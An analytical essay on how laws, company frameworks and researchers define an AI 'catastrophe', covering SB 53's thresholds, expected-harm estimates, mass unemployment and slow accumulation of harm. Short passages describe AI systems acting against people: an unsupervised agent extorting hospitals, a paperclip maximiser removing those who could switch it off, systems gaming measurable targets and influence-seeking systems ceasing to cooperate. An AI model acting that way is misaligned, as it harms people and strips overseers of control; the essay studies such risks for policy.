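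The Act requires courts to construe it liberally, which favours a wider reading. But the legislators removed the reference to rights in money during drafting, which suggests a narrower one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by "narrowing and refining various definitions", though it didn't mention the property wording specifically. The July wording would probably have made it easier to count a frozen account or an unpaid invoice. I doubt it would have covered future wages either, because most workers have no right to them.

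On a narrow reading, the CrowdStrike outage might fall below $1 billion after all, because much of the $5.4 billion was presumably lost business and the computers worked again once technicians had repaired them. If lawmakers want a threshold to cover large outages, they should explicitly mention interrupted business and loss of use.

The $300 billion in the layoffs example would shrink for similar reasons, since most of the lost earnings would no longer count. The bad loans might still count, because a loan is an asset of the bank and a default reduces its value. Even if lost earnings counted, emergency public support that replaces them shouldn't be added, because that would count part of the same harm twice. A definition meant to include economic displacement therefore needs a separate measure for it, such as lost household income after benefits, because changing the dollar threshold for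 property wouldn't capture those losses.

### Does anyone have a reason for these numbers?

Kasirzadeh objects that companies set such thresholds without clear and rigorous justification. It isn't obvious why a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage rather than hundreds of millions. Kasirzadeh adds that whoever picks the figure gains some authority over how society values human life. The lack of justification also makes the thresholds easier to manipulate. A company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its own model falls into a lower risk class and faces weaker rules. Countries that adopt different figures could also end up in conflict over them.

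SB 53's history supports part of this worry. Its opponents won some changes, including the exclusion of equity losses. But halving the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 went against them, because it widened the law. What a definition counts as a loss therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny for signs of lobbying as its numerical thresholds.

The usual reply is that a law needs a fixed line even if no argument determines exactly where it should be. People don't become wise on their eighteenth birthday, but a voting age of 18 is much easier to administer than a test of wisdom. In Kasirzadeh's own terms, a measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A casualty threshold's validity may be in doubt, but it is very reliable, since two officials with the same list of victims will reach the same answer.

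SB 53 partly addresses this kind of reliability. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of who is regulated, it must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training a model. The law doesn't set these aims for its harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the same reasons apply.

I find the reply convincing as a defence of having a line, but it gives no reason to put the line at 50 rather than 500, or to value a casualty at $20 million in one definition and $100,000 in another. Kasirzadeh suggests that international groups of ethicists, economists, AI researchers and policymakers should work out reasons for the figures and decide how often to review them. They could probably agree more easily on a consistent exchange rate between deaths and dollars than on the threshold itself.

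The exact number may matter less for safeguards than this argument suggests. A developer has to judge in advance whether its model could contribute to more than 50 casualties. Any forecast of deaths from a pathogen release could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so moving the line from 50 to 100 would rarely change that judgment. However, it could easily change whether a past event meets the definition.

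### Expected harm instead of a worst case

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed another basis for thresholds on misuse. Rather than ask whether a single event could pass a certain size, they estimate how much harm a model adds in an average year. For each way of misusing the model, the expected annual harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across all the types of misuse. They then multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, lower if the company vets its users, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the weights.

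Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to release a pathogen and that a successful release kills 2,000 people. If AI raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, expected deaths rise by 180 a year, from 20 to 200. Even at the higher rate, nobody would die in about nine years out of ten.

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion in expected harm a year. About 73% of that total comes from fairly ordinary crime such as phishing and email fraud. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion. They describe these figures as illustrations. They chose most of the inputs by judgement and assumed that defenders gain nothing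 from AI.

The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total. They acknowledge the mismatch, but it makes the method less useful for defining catastrophe, because a million small frauds can add up to an enormous expected harm without any single catastrophic event. The method also only partly answers Kasirzadeh's objection, because someone still has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable, and Anterola and colleagues take their figure from a statute that doesn't justify it.

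The proposal does offer a common test. Anterola and colleagues want every company to meet the same minimum standard, measured in the same way, though companies could be stricter. For cyberattacks, their lowest trigger is a model that can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while the earlier models they list never did. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no such threshold. Under the proposal, both companies would have had to respond. Anterola and colleagues say they would keep this trigger even if their dollar estimates changed, so it doesn't really depend on expected harm.

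They couldn't set a threshold for biological weapons. They would count casualties rather than dollars, to avoid putting a contestable price on a life, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record from which to estimate N, P or h, or against which to check experts' guesses. They also found no existing test that covers the whole process from planning to release, has been independently validated, and is still hard enough to tell the best models apart. The method is therefore least useful in cases like the port city, where a single successful attack could kill thousands.

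## When social disruption counts as catastrophe

A threshold in deaths or dollars is useful only once someone has decided which kinds of harm count towards it. The UN's definition of disaster covers social disruption, such as job losses and declining trust in institutions, as well as deaths and destroyed buildings. This makes it difficult to keep catastrophe separate from social disruption, as many people would like to do.

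The OECD applied the same idea to AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, proposed the term "AI disaster" for a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope". They adapted it from the definitions of the UN and the Red Cross. An AI incident is serious if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

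- death, or serious harm to people's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The layoffs in the second invented event could meet this definition. It covers indirect harm from ordinary use, so the suicides and overdoses could count even though the AI systems worked as their buyers intended. Perset and Aranda also treat financial harm as harm to property, and they worded the definition so that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. If the layoffs met the definition and also strained the country's ability to cope, they would be an AI disaster.

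The word "test" makes the definition of an AI disaster easy to meet. The effects can be local, so disruption in a single town could be enough. Suppose a call centre employs a fifth of a town's workers and replaces them all with AI. If the job centre and the food bank can't keep up, the town has arguably had an AI disaster, though hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. The OECD's scheme has no category above disaster.

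### Disasters and catastrophes

Some disaster researchers do use a higher category. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli argued that a catastrophe differs from a disaster in kind, just as a disaster differs from an everyday emergency. He gave six differences in SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay that the Social Science Research Council published after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In a catastrophe:

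- most or all of a community's buildings suffer heavy damage, including the ones that emergency services work from;
- local officials can't do their usual jobs, often well into the recovery;
- nearby communities can't help, because they are in trouble too;
- most everyday functions, such as work, school, transport and electricity, stop at the same time;
- national media cover the event for longer and check rumours less carefully;
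- national leaders have to get involved, and a symbolic visit isn't enough.

The list does not include the number of deaths. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on the island of St Croix in 1989, and Quarantelli treats it as a catastrophe, although it killed only a few people there. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 killed thousands, but he calls it a major disaster because the city lost less than 2% of its housing and life in many areas went on almost as normal.

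He distinguished disasters from catastrophes to help planners. His earlier paper, *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), argues that these differences should affect how people plan for and manage a crisis. Planners preparing for a disaster can assume that the local fire chief will be at work and that the next town will send ambulances, but they can't assume either when preparing for a catastrophe.

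Mass unemployment meets few of the criteria on the list. National leaders would certainly get involved, and neighbouring countries might be unable to help if companies everywhere bought the same AI systems at once, but buildings stay intact, officials go to work and the electricity stays on. The pathogen release doesn't fit much better. An outbreak that kills 2,000 people over four months leaves the port city's buildings intact, and other cities can still send doctors unless the disease reaches them too. Quarantelli would probably have called both events disasters rather than catastrophes, though he worked mainly from storms, floods and earthquakes and left open how terrorist attacks fit his scheme.

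Definitions of AI catastrophe are based on whether the harm kills people or destroys things, whether it exceeds what a society can cope with, whether the society can recover, or how much of the society it reaches.

### Death or physical destruction

The easiest rule to apply is that a catastrophe has to kill people or wreck things. Officials can check this fairly quickly, and it matches how most people use the word. Under this rule unemployment is never a catastrophe in itself, however many people lose their jobs.

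If indirect deaths such as suicides and overdoses count, the rule no longer separates the layoffs from the pathogen, because the layoffs led to as many deaths. A lawmaker could exclude all indirect deaths, but that would also exclude patients who die because a cyberattack has cut the power to their hospital. Excluding only suicides and overdoses would avoid this problem, but the lawmaker would then have to explain why those deaths matter less.

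The rule also leaves out some events that many people would call catastrophic. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to end free elections permanently without killing anyone or damaging any buildings.

### Coping capacity

CNAS and the OECD consider a society's ability to respond when deciding whether a disruption is a catastrophe. The harm can be economic. CNAS's examples of possible AI catastrophes include financial meltdowns caused by AI trading.

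This test gives the same harm more weight where people are less able to bear it, which seems right. Suppose AI replaces 500,000 call-centre workers in a rich country with generous unemployment insurance, and another 500,000 in a poor country that earns much of its foreign income from call centres. The rich country pays the benefits and keeps functioning, but the poor country loses export earnings and tax revenue at once, and may need a foreign loan to pay its nurses.

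Whether a disruption counts as a catastrophe also depends on how the government responds. CNAS includes effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", so a rich country might turn a manageable disruption into a catastrophe by refusing to support unemployed workers it could easily help. It would be odd to call this an AI catastrophe if the same technology did far less damage in the country next door.

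Unemployment can also exhaust a state's capacity to cope. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues worried about a slow loss of jobs leading to falling tax receipts, huge deficits and civil unrest. Many governments rely heavily on wage taxes, so the money for benefits shrinks as more people need it, unless the government taxes the companies that gained. CNAS similarly argues that if AI tools make it harder for the public to find and trust information, a state may fail to handle a crisis it could once have managed.

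### Recovery

Whether a society can recover separates existential catastrophes from lesser ones, but it is much less useful for separating catastrophes from disruption, because societies have recovered from almost everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes catastrophic risks as ones that allow for eventual recovery, and lists the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a historical example. Europe recovered, so the Black Death would not count as a catastrophe if the harm had to be permanent.

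A society can also recover from unemployment even if some workers never do. A 58-year-old clerk whose occupation disappears may never earn as much again, but her country can still recover if her children find other work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar standard to civilisations, which can recover without restoring today's institutions or technologies as long as a viable human future remains possible. By the same reasoning, an economy could recover without restoring any of the lost clerical jobs.

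But prosperity doesn't prove that a society has recovered. The same paper describes a future in which people are alive and well off but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. It adds that handing decisions to AI systems doesn't by itself amount to such a loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Whether 40% unemployment in a country counted as a catastrophe would therefore depend less on the number of jobs than on whether voters still had a say.

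### Breadth across society

A harm can also count as a catastrophe because it affects so much of society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sets the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people, with the effects spread over a wide area. People only have to be affected to count toward this total, so mass unemployment could qualify. If every worker who loses a job supports two other people, it would take about 270 million job losses to reach the threshold. The several million layoffs in the second invented event fall far short.

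Some of the paper's own examples also fall short of the threshold of 10% of the world's population. One is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, and only India and China have that many people. An attack that shut every bank in the United States would directly affect about 4% of the world's population, although the damage would surely spread abroad.

"Affected" is also a weak condition, because a small rise in electricity prices could affect a billion people without doing any of them much harm. A breadth test therefore needs some minimum harm per person. Breadth can also mean the number of activities that stop, as in Quarantelli's list. Mass unemployment might reach most families in a country while shops, schools and hospitals stayed open, whereas a payment system failure might close most of them for a day but have little lasting effect.

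A definition can combine the tests by requiring both that a national government can't cope and that the harm reaches a tenth of the country's people. This would exclude the call-centre town and the layoffs in the rich country, but include a collapse in employment that bankrupts a state. It might suit an official who organises international aid, but would be much less useful to an AI developer, because the developer can't know in advance how competent each government will be.

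### What the Delphi study measured

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm through inequality and unemployment. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

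The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Sixty-six experts said they knew about inequality and employment. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

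Even with those efforts, the experts on average gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Taken at face value, these estimates mean AI is almost as likely to cause a catastrophe through the labour market as through weapons and cyberattacks.

The scale behind these figures covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows the top two levels for five of them.

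| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | regional or national collapse | continental or global collapse |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | economic collapse, $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Democratic norms | breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |
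| Privacy | from a breach affecting over 1 million people to widespread surveillance | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other five are property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights. None of the ten is about work, so an expert who thought mass unemployment would be catastrophic had to express that view through another harm, most obviously lost income.

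Relatively few lost jobs are enough to reach the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic on the scale. One of the experts pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would together lose that much if they were out of work for a year, and thought this could easily happen in a future that was good overall. A million people is about 0.6% of the American workforce, and $100 billion is about 0.3% of what the American economy produces in a year. Both are far short of the "economic collapse" listed beside the figure in the scale. An authoritarian takeover of one country falls in the lower category of "severe".

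Saeri and colleagues first set the figure even lower, at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels. The expert who gave the example about engineers asked which level to choose in such cases.

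Adding up lost wages also overstates the loss to society, because the wages aren't destroyed like goods in a warehouse fire. When an AI system replaces an engineer, the employer saves the salary, and some of it may reach customers as lower prices or shareholders as profit. The engineer is still worse off, and society may be worse off too if the gains go to people who need them less.

Some of the 66 experts probably used the low money threshold, while others pictured an economic collapse or a political breakdown. If all of them had applied the threshold literally, 11% would be surprisingly low, because it would mean they thought AI was unlikely to cost workers $100 billion worldwide in five years. But if, for example, one expert in ten used the threshold and gave a 90% chance, while the rest imagined a collapse and gave 2%, the average would be about 11%.

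Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%. They also suggest that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic economic shift, which would lower the unemployment figure. However, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, stayed at 5% or higher even with mitigations. Part of the 11% may therefore reflect a general habit of assigning a few percentage points to the worst outcome.

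The result is decent evidence that people who study AI's effects on work take very large economic harm seriously, but it isn't a forecast of mass unemployment. Readers of the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could easily miss the difference, because the site's short definition of catastrophic harm includes the $100 billion figure but not the words "economic collapse".

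### Why some authors count mass unemployment

*The AI Risk Spectrum* is unusual in naming mass unemployment as a possible catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes severe disruption of the global order in its definition, but it treats unemployment as an early step toward catastrophe. In its example, automation causes mass unemployment, which causes political instability and societal breakdown. None of the six catastrophic risks it analyses is economic.

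This causal argument gives governments a good reason to prepare early for mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to call the unemployment itself a catastrophe. Drought can cause famine, so it makes sense for governments to monitor rainfall, but a drought that ends before anyone goes hungry isn't a famine. Anyone who relies on the argument would also have to show that unemployment on the expected scale usually brings down governments.

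A better argument is that losing work can be a grave harm even if it leads to no further harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. AI systems might become better than people at every activity that gives life meaning, leaving people safe and comfortable but without a sense of purpose. Unemployment benefits couldn't fully make up for that loss. But people differ widely in how much they value their jobs. A surgeon might lose her sense of purpose without her job, while a clerk who types invoice numbers all day might be delighted to stop if the income continued. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to count a world in which nobody has anything worthwhile to do as a catastrophe than to count the several million layoffs in the invented event as one.

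The argument from consistency is harder to answer. If a financial crash that costs a country $300 billion can be a catastrophe, as the CNAS definition allows, it seems arbitrary to exclude layoffs that cost people the same amount. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that a crash happens too fast for a government to respond, while layoffs over four years leave time to raise taxes and pay benefits. Layoffs also produce gains for someone, which the government can tax. That reply is convincing only if the government does tax those gains, because otherwise families lose their homes in both cases.

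### Why laws and companies leave it out

Under California's definition and those copied from it, a catastrophe must involve a model doing one of a few listed things, and replacing a worker isn't among them. Company frameworks are similar. According to *Dimensional Characterization*, the industry's Frontier Model Forum has agreed on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

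The best reason for this is practical. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a pathogen, but can't usefully train it to refuse to process invoices whenever a clerk might lose a job. The developer often won't know whether a customer is replacing staff or clearing a backlog. Saeri and colleagues, who do count economic collapse as catastrophic, still assign such problems to competition policy, labour protections and other government action, because safety teams at AI companies can't solve them. One of their experts compared chatbot makers to solar cell manufacturers, who aren't responsible for coal miners' jobs.

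This is a good reason to keep unemployment out of a developer's safety duties, but it doesn't show that unemployment can't be catastrophic. Developers can't do much about a government's decision to start a war either, and a war can still be a catastrophe. A legislature could leave SB 53 as it is and still ask the labour department to prepare for an employment catastrophe. The law's definition causes problems only when people treat it as covering everything worth worrying about, rather than just what developers are responsible for.

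Another reason is that job losses come from the same use of AI that produces its benefits. Cheaper accounting helps every small business that pays for it, whereas a pathogen release benefits only the attackers. A law that classified widespread automation as a catastrophic risk might discourage useful products, though this is much less of a concern if companies only have to publish an assessment.

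### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to treat economic harm as an ordinary policy problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but expect this to take decades and its downsides, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks, over drastic attempts to control the technology.

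Their argument depends on separating several steps. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies then build products with it, people and firms decide to use them, and use spreads as organisations change how they work. A sudden improvement in methods needn't cause a sudden change in the economy, because the later steps take time. After Edison opened his first central generating station, the full productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

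Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect that once AI makes a task cheap, people will move to tasks it can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. They therefore think it implausible that a vast part of the economy will be automated at a single moment.

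If they are right, mass unemployment would rarely exceed a rich country's ability to cope, because the government would have decades to respond. But this depends on their prediction of how fast companies will adopt AI, and they say that they are describing a median outcome and can't be certain of it. The figures on working hours are also two years old. If companies adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity, then by the same argument governments might not cope.

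People who disagree about whether job loss could be a catastrophe may therefore agree on the definition and disagree about how fast AI will spread. Better data on adoption could help settle that disagreement. It wouldn't settle a disagreement with someone who thinks a catastrophe has to kill people, because the speed of layoffs doesn't matter under that definition.

Slow change can also hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have already lost many jobs. Gradual adjustment in the rest of the economy does little to help a translator whose income has halved.

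### The European Union's terms

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" rather than "catastrophe" as its main legal term for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be specific to those models' capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects must be able to spread at scale.

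"Society as a whole" is broad enough to include mass unemployment, at least if it resulted from abilities that only the most capable models have. The EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, is more specific and does not list unemployment. *Dimensional Characterization* reports that it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation goes beyond California's list, since it can damage a society without killing anyone or destroying property.

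The code also describes features that help companies identify systemic risks, including how fast a harm develops, whether it cascades and how hard it is to reverse. Layoffs over four years don't develop especially fast, but they could cascade if laid-off workers spent less and other businesses then had to cut staff too.

The Act's other term, "serious incident", applies to harm that has already happened. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The infrastructure clause does not require casualties or a minimum financial loss, so an AI malfunction that permanently disabled a power grid would qualify even if nobody was hurt. A failure like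 the CrowdStrike outage might not qualify under that clause, because the disruption was reversible.

The OECD modelled its definition of a serious AI incident on an earlier draft of this one, but the two would probably treat the layoffs differently. The Act requires an incident or a malfunction, and the companies' AI systems worked properly. The OECD's wording also covers ordinary use and includes harm to communities. If a country copied that wording into a reporting law, the layoffs could become reportable, and the country would have to decide which of several thousand employers should report the suicides.

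## One event or slow accumulation

The layoffs in the second invented event took four years, and no single day would have looked like a catastrophe. Whether they add up to one depends on the definition, which can require a single incident, count harm over a fixed period such as five years, or set no time limit.

A time limit can apply to the cause of the harm or to the harm itself. The group in the port city releases its pathogen on one day, but people go on dying for four months. The release meets a time limit on the cause, because all the deaths come from a single incident. It could fail a time limit on the harm that counted only deaths in the first two weeks, when most of the eventual victims would still be alive.

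### A tenth of humanity in five years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave this definition in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament asked about extinction separately and, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, defined it as the world's population falling below 5,000. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

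The five-year window excludes some of the worst events in history. Astral Codex Ten points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the people alive at the time, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether any recorded event would qualify.

A slow climate disaster probably wouldn't meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe either, even though the tournament asked participants how much the planet would warm. Suppose heat, floods and failed harvests killed an extra 20 million people every year for 50 years. The total would be a billion deaths, more than a tenth of today's population, but any five-year period would contain only 100 million of them, or about 1.2% of that population. Similarly, if AI systems slowly wore down hospitals, food supplies and governments, the deaths might never be close enough together to count. A low forecast of catastrophe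 in the tournament therefore isn't evidence that slow harm is unlikely.

Forecasters still have a good reason to use a time window. Smoking kills roughly 7 to 8 million people a year, which adds up to a tenth of humanity in about a century. Without a window, cigarettes would meet the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and so might any widely used product with a small death rate. The window excludes such steady harms, but it doesn't have to be five years long. A 20-year window would still exclude cigarettes and would include some of the slower disasters.

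### How "scheme" disappeared from California's bill

SB 53 limits which causes of harm it covers. In early July 2025, the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that wording in its July analysis, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) also reported it. By September 5, only "single incident" remained of that phrase.

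LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, and no later ones before the governor signed the bill on September 29, so one of those three must have removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The reason is less clear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed folding the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk among the changes that met opponents' objections, but it didn't mention the removed words. Opponents may have asked for the removal, or the drafters may simply have left the words out when they merged the two definitions.

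The change could matter a great deal for a long criminal campaign. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent extorts $5 million from each of 300 hospitals over eight months, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the July wording this is plainly one scheme, but under the enacted wording the developer could argue that these are 300 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. The Act doesn't define "incident" as a standalone term, so a court would have to decide.

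Insurance disputes show how hard it can be to decide what counts as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that two planes meant two "occurrences", which would have doubled the payout. In 2004, two New York juries reached different answers for groups of insurers whose contracts were worded differently.

The single-incident rule can also split up harm caused by one flaw. If a model gives expert help to ten unconnected groups, and each of them poisons eight people with a chemical weapon, 80 people are dead or injured but no single attack passes the threshold of 50. The developer has only one flaw to fix, so it would make sense to count the casualties together.

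Restoring the July wording would cover the hospitals and might cover the poisonings. It wouldn't extend SB 53 to unemployment, because thousands of employers who separately decide to replace their clerks aren't taking part in one scheme. A legislature can therefore count harm that accumulates without making its definition open-ended.

### Harm that is too slow for a company's framework

Meta (2025) also set a time criterion, requiring a catastrophic outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable". The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the phrase. People must feel the effects as soon as the outcome occurs, or the effects must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm that nobody can stop, such as an untreatable disease that takes years to spread, can therefore meet the criterion.

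The second version of Meta's framework adds that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Meta thus accepts that a gradual harm can be catastrophic. It calls such harms serious but leaves them to its other safety processes instead of covering them in this framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives a similar reason for treating some risks specially. Among other features, their effects could be instantaneous, or irreversible once triggered. This reasoning makes sense for safeguards, because the maker of a product that does damage slowly has time to notice and withdraw it, but after a pathogen release it is too late. The argument is weaker when the maker does not want to withdraw the product. A company may see that its systems are slowly making a country's institutions more fragile and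 still carry on, because each sale is profitable and competitors would take its customers if it stopped.

Not all of Meta's own examples fit the criterion. One of its catastrophic outcomes is large-scale fraud, including scams in which criminals groom each victim before taking the money. Those losses build up one victim at a time, so although a victim may never recover the money, the company could stop the scheme long before the total became enormous.

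For loss of control, Meta counts the failure of important means of control, such as the ability to monitor an AI system while it runs, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, without trying to say how quickly. The relevant moment is therefore when people lose the ability to prevent that harm, which may be well before anyone is hurt.

### Many small failures and one collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that discussions of existential catastrophe have focused too much on sudden events. She quotes Ord, who uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. In the conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her alternative is the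 accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

She compares the two by following a disturbance through a network of connected systems, such as markets, governments and armies.

| Stage | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal | Many AI systems cause separate, local problems |
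| Spread | The system reaches almost everything that is connected to it | Each problem spreads through a few related parts of society |
| Growth | Each gain in resources makes the next gain easier, and nothing pushes back | The problems make one another worse, and society becomes less able to correct them |
| End | Extinction or permanent decline follows quickly | A further shock sets off the collapse |

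Her example of the decisive kind is Bostrom's imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power stations because these help it make more paperclips, and it removes the people who might switch it off.

The accumulative example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda and fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, so people censor themselves and trust the state less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have blocked the taxes that would have paid for a basic income. Trading systems react to one another so fast that markets have become unstable.

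None of this ends civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't believe official instructions, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they weren't designed for. Each government is too busy at home to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

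The example shows how separate problems can combine. A blackout is much more dangerous in a country where people distrust the authorities, and a market crash does more damage where many families already have no wages. But the final shock is too large to illustrate Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile. A simultaneous attack on three continents might well be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. A regional blackout that engineers would normally repair within a week would have been a better example.

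The accumulative hypothesis also doesn't always conflict with a time limit. In the 2040 example, the problems build up for more than a decade, but most of the deaths would probably come soon after the blackout. If they reached a tenth of humanity within five years, they would meet the tournament's definition. They might also meet a single-incident rule, because the attack is one incident, although how to divide the harm between the attack and the earlier damage is a separate question.

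The first of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began as a health crisis in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Interconnection can also help recovery, because a country that still has power can send fuel, food and engineers to one that doesn't.

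The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. She replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story, and that researchers should develop warning signs and computer simulations. She compares the necessary monitoring to how financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. This research programme is sensible, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it doesn't yet provide a definition that an official could use to decide whether a country had passed one.

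### Losing influence without a takeover

Another argument does not depend on the collapse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published *What Failure Looks Like* in 2019. The essay's first half starts from the fact that AI systems are easier to train towards goals that people can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a company's profits than to make it useful to society.

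At first people notice when a measure is misleading and correct it. For example, a police chief sees that reported burglaries have fallen only because the new online form is so hard to use, and orders a better measure. But as AI systems run more of the economy and government, the connections become too complicated for people to follow, and the systems get better at producing figures that look good. Reformers then have to compete with many systems working towards the old targets. People gradually lose their ability to steer society, with no particular day on which it happens. The second half of the essay describes a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating with people.

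Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed the slow version of an AI catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. If AI systems can replace people as workers, customers, voters' representatives, writers and soldiers, institutions can succeed even if they serve people badly.

Companies need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want to buy. If AI does most of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and people have less influence over what the economy produces. Companies could prosper by selling computing power, energy and machinery to one another. Households might receive enough to live on but still have little effect on where investment goes.

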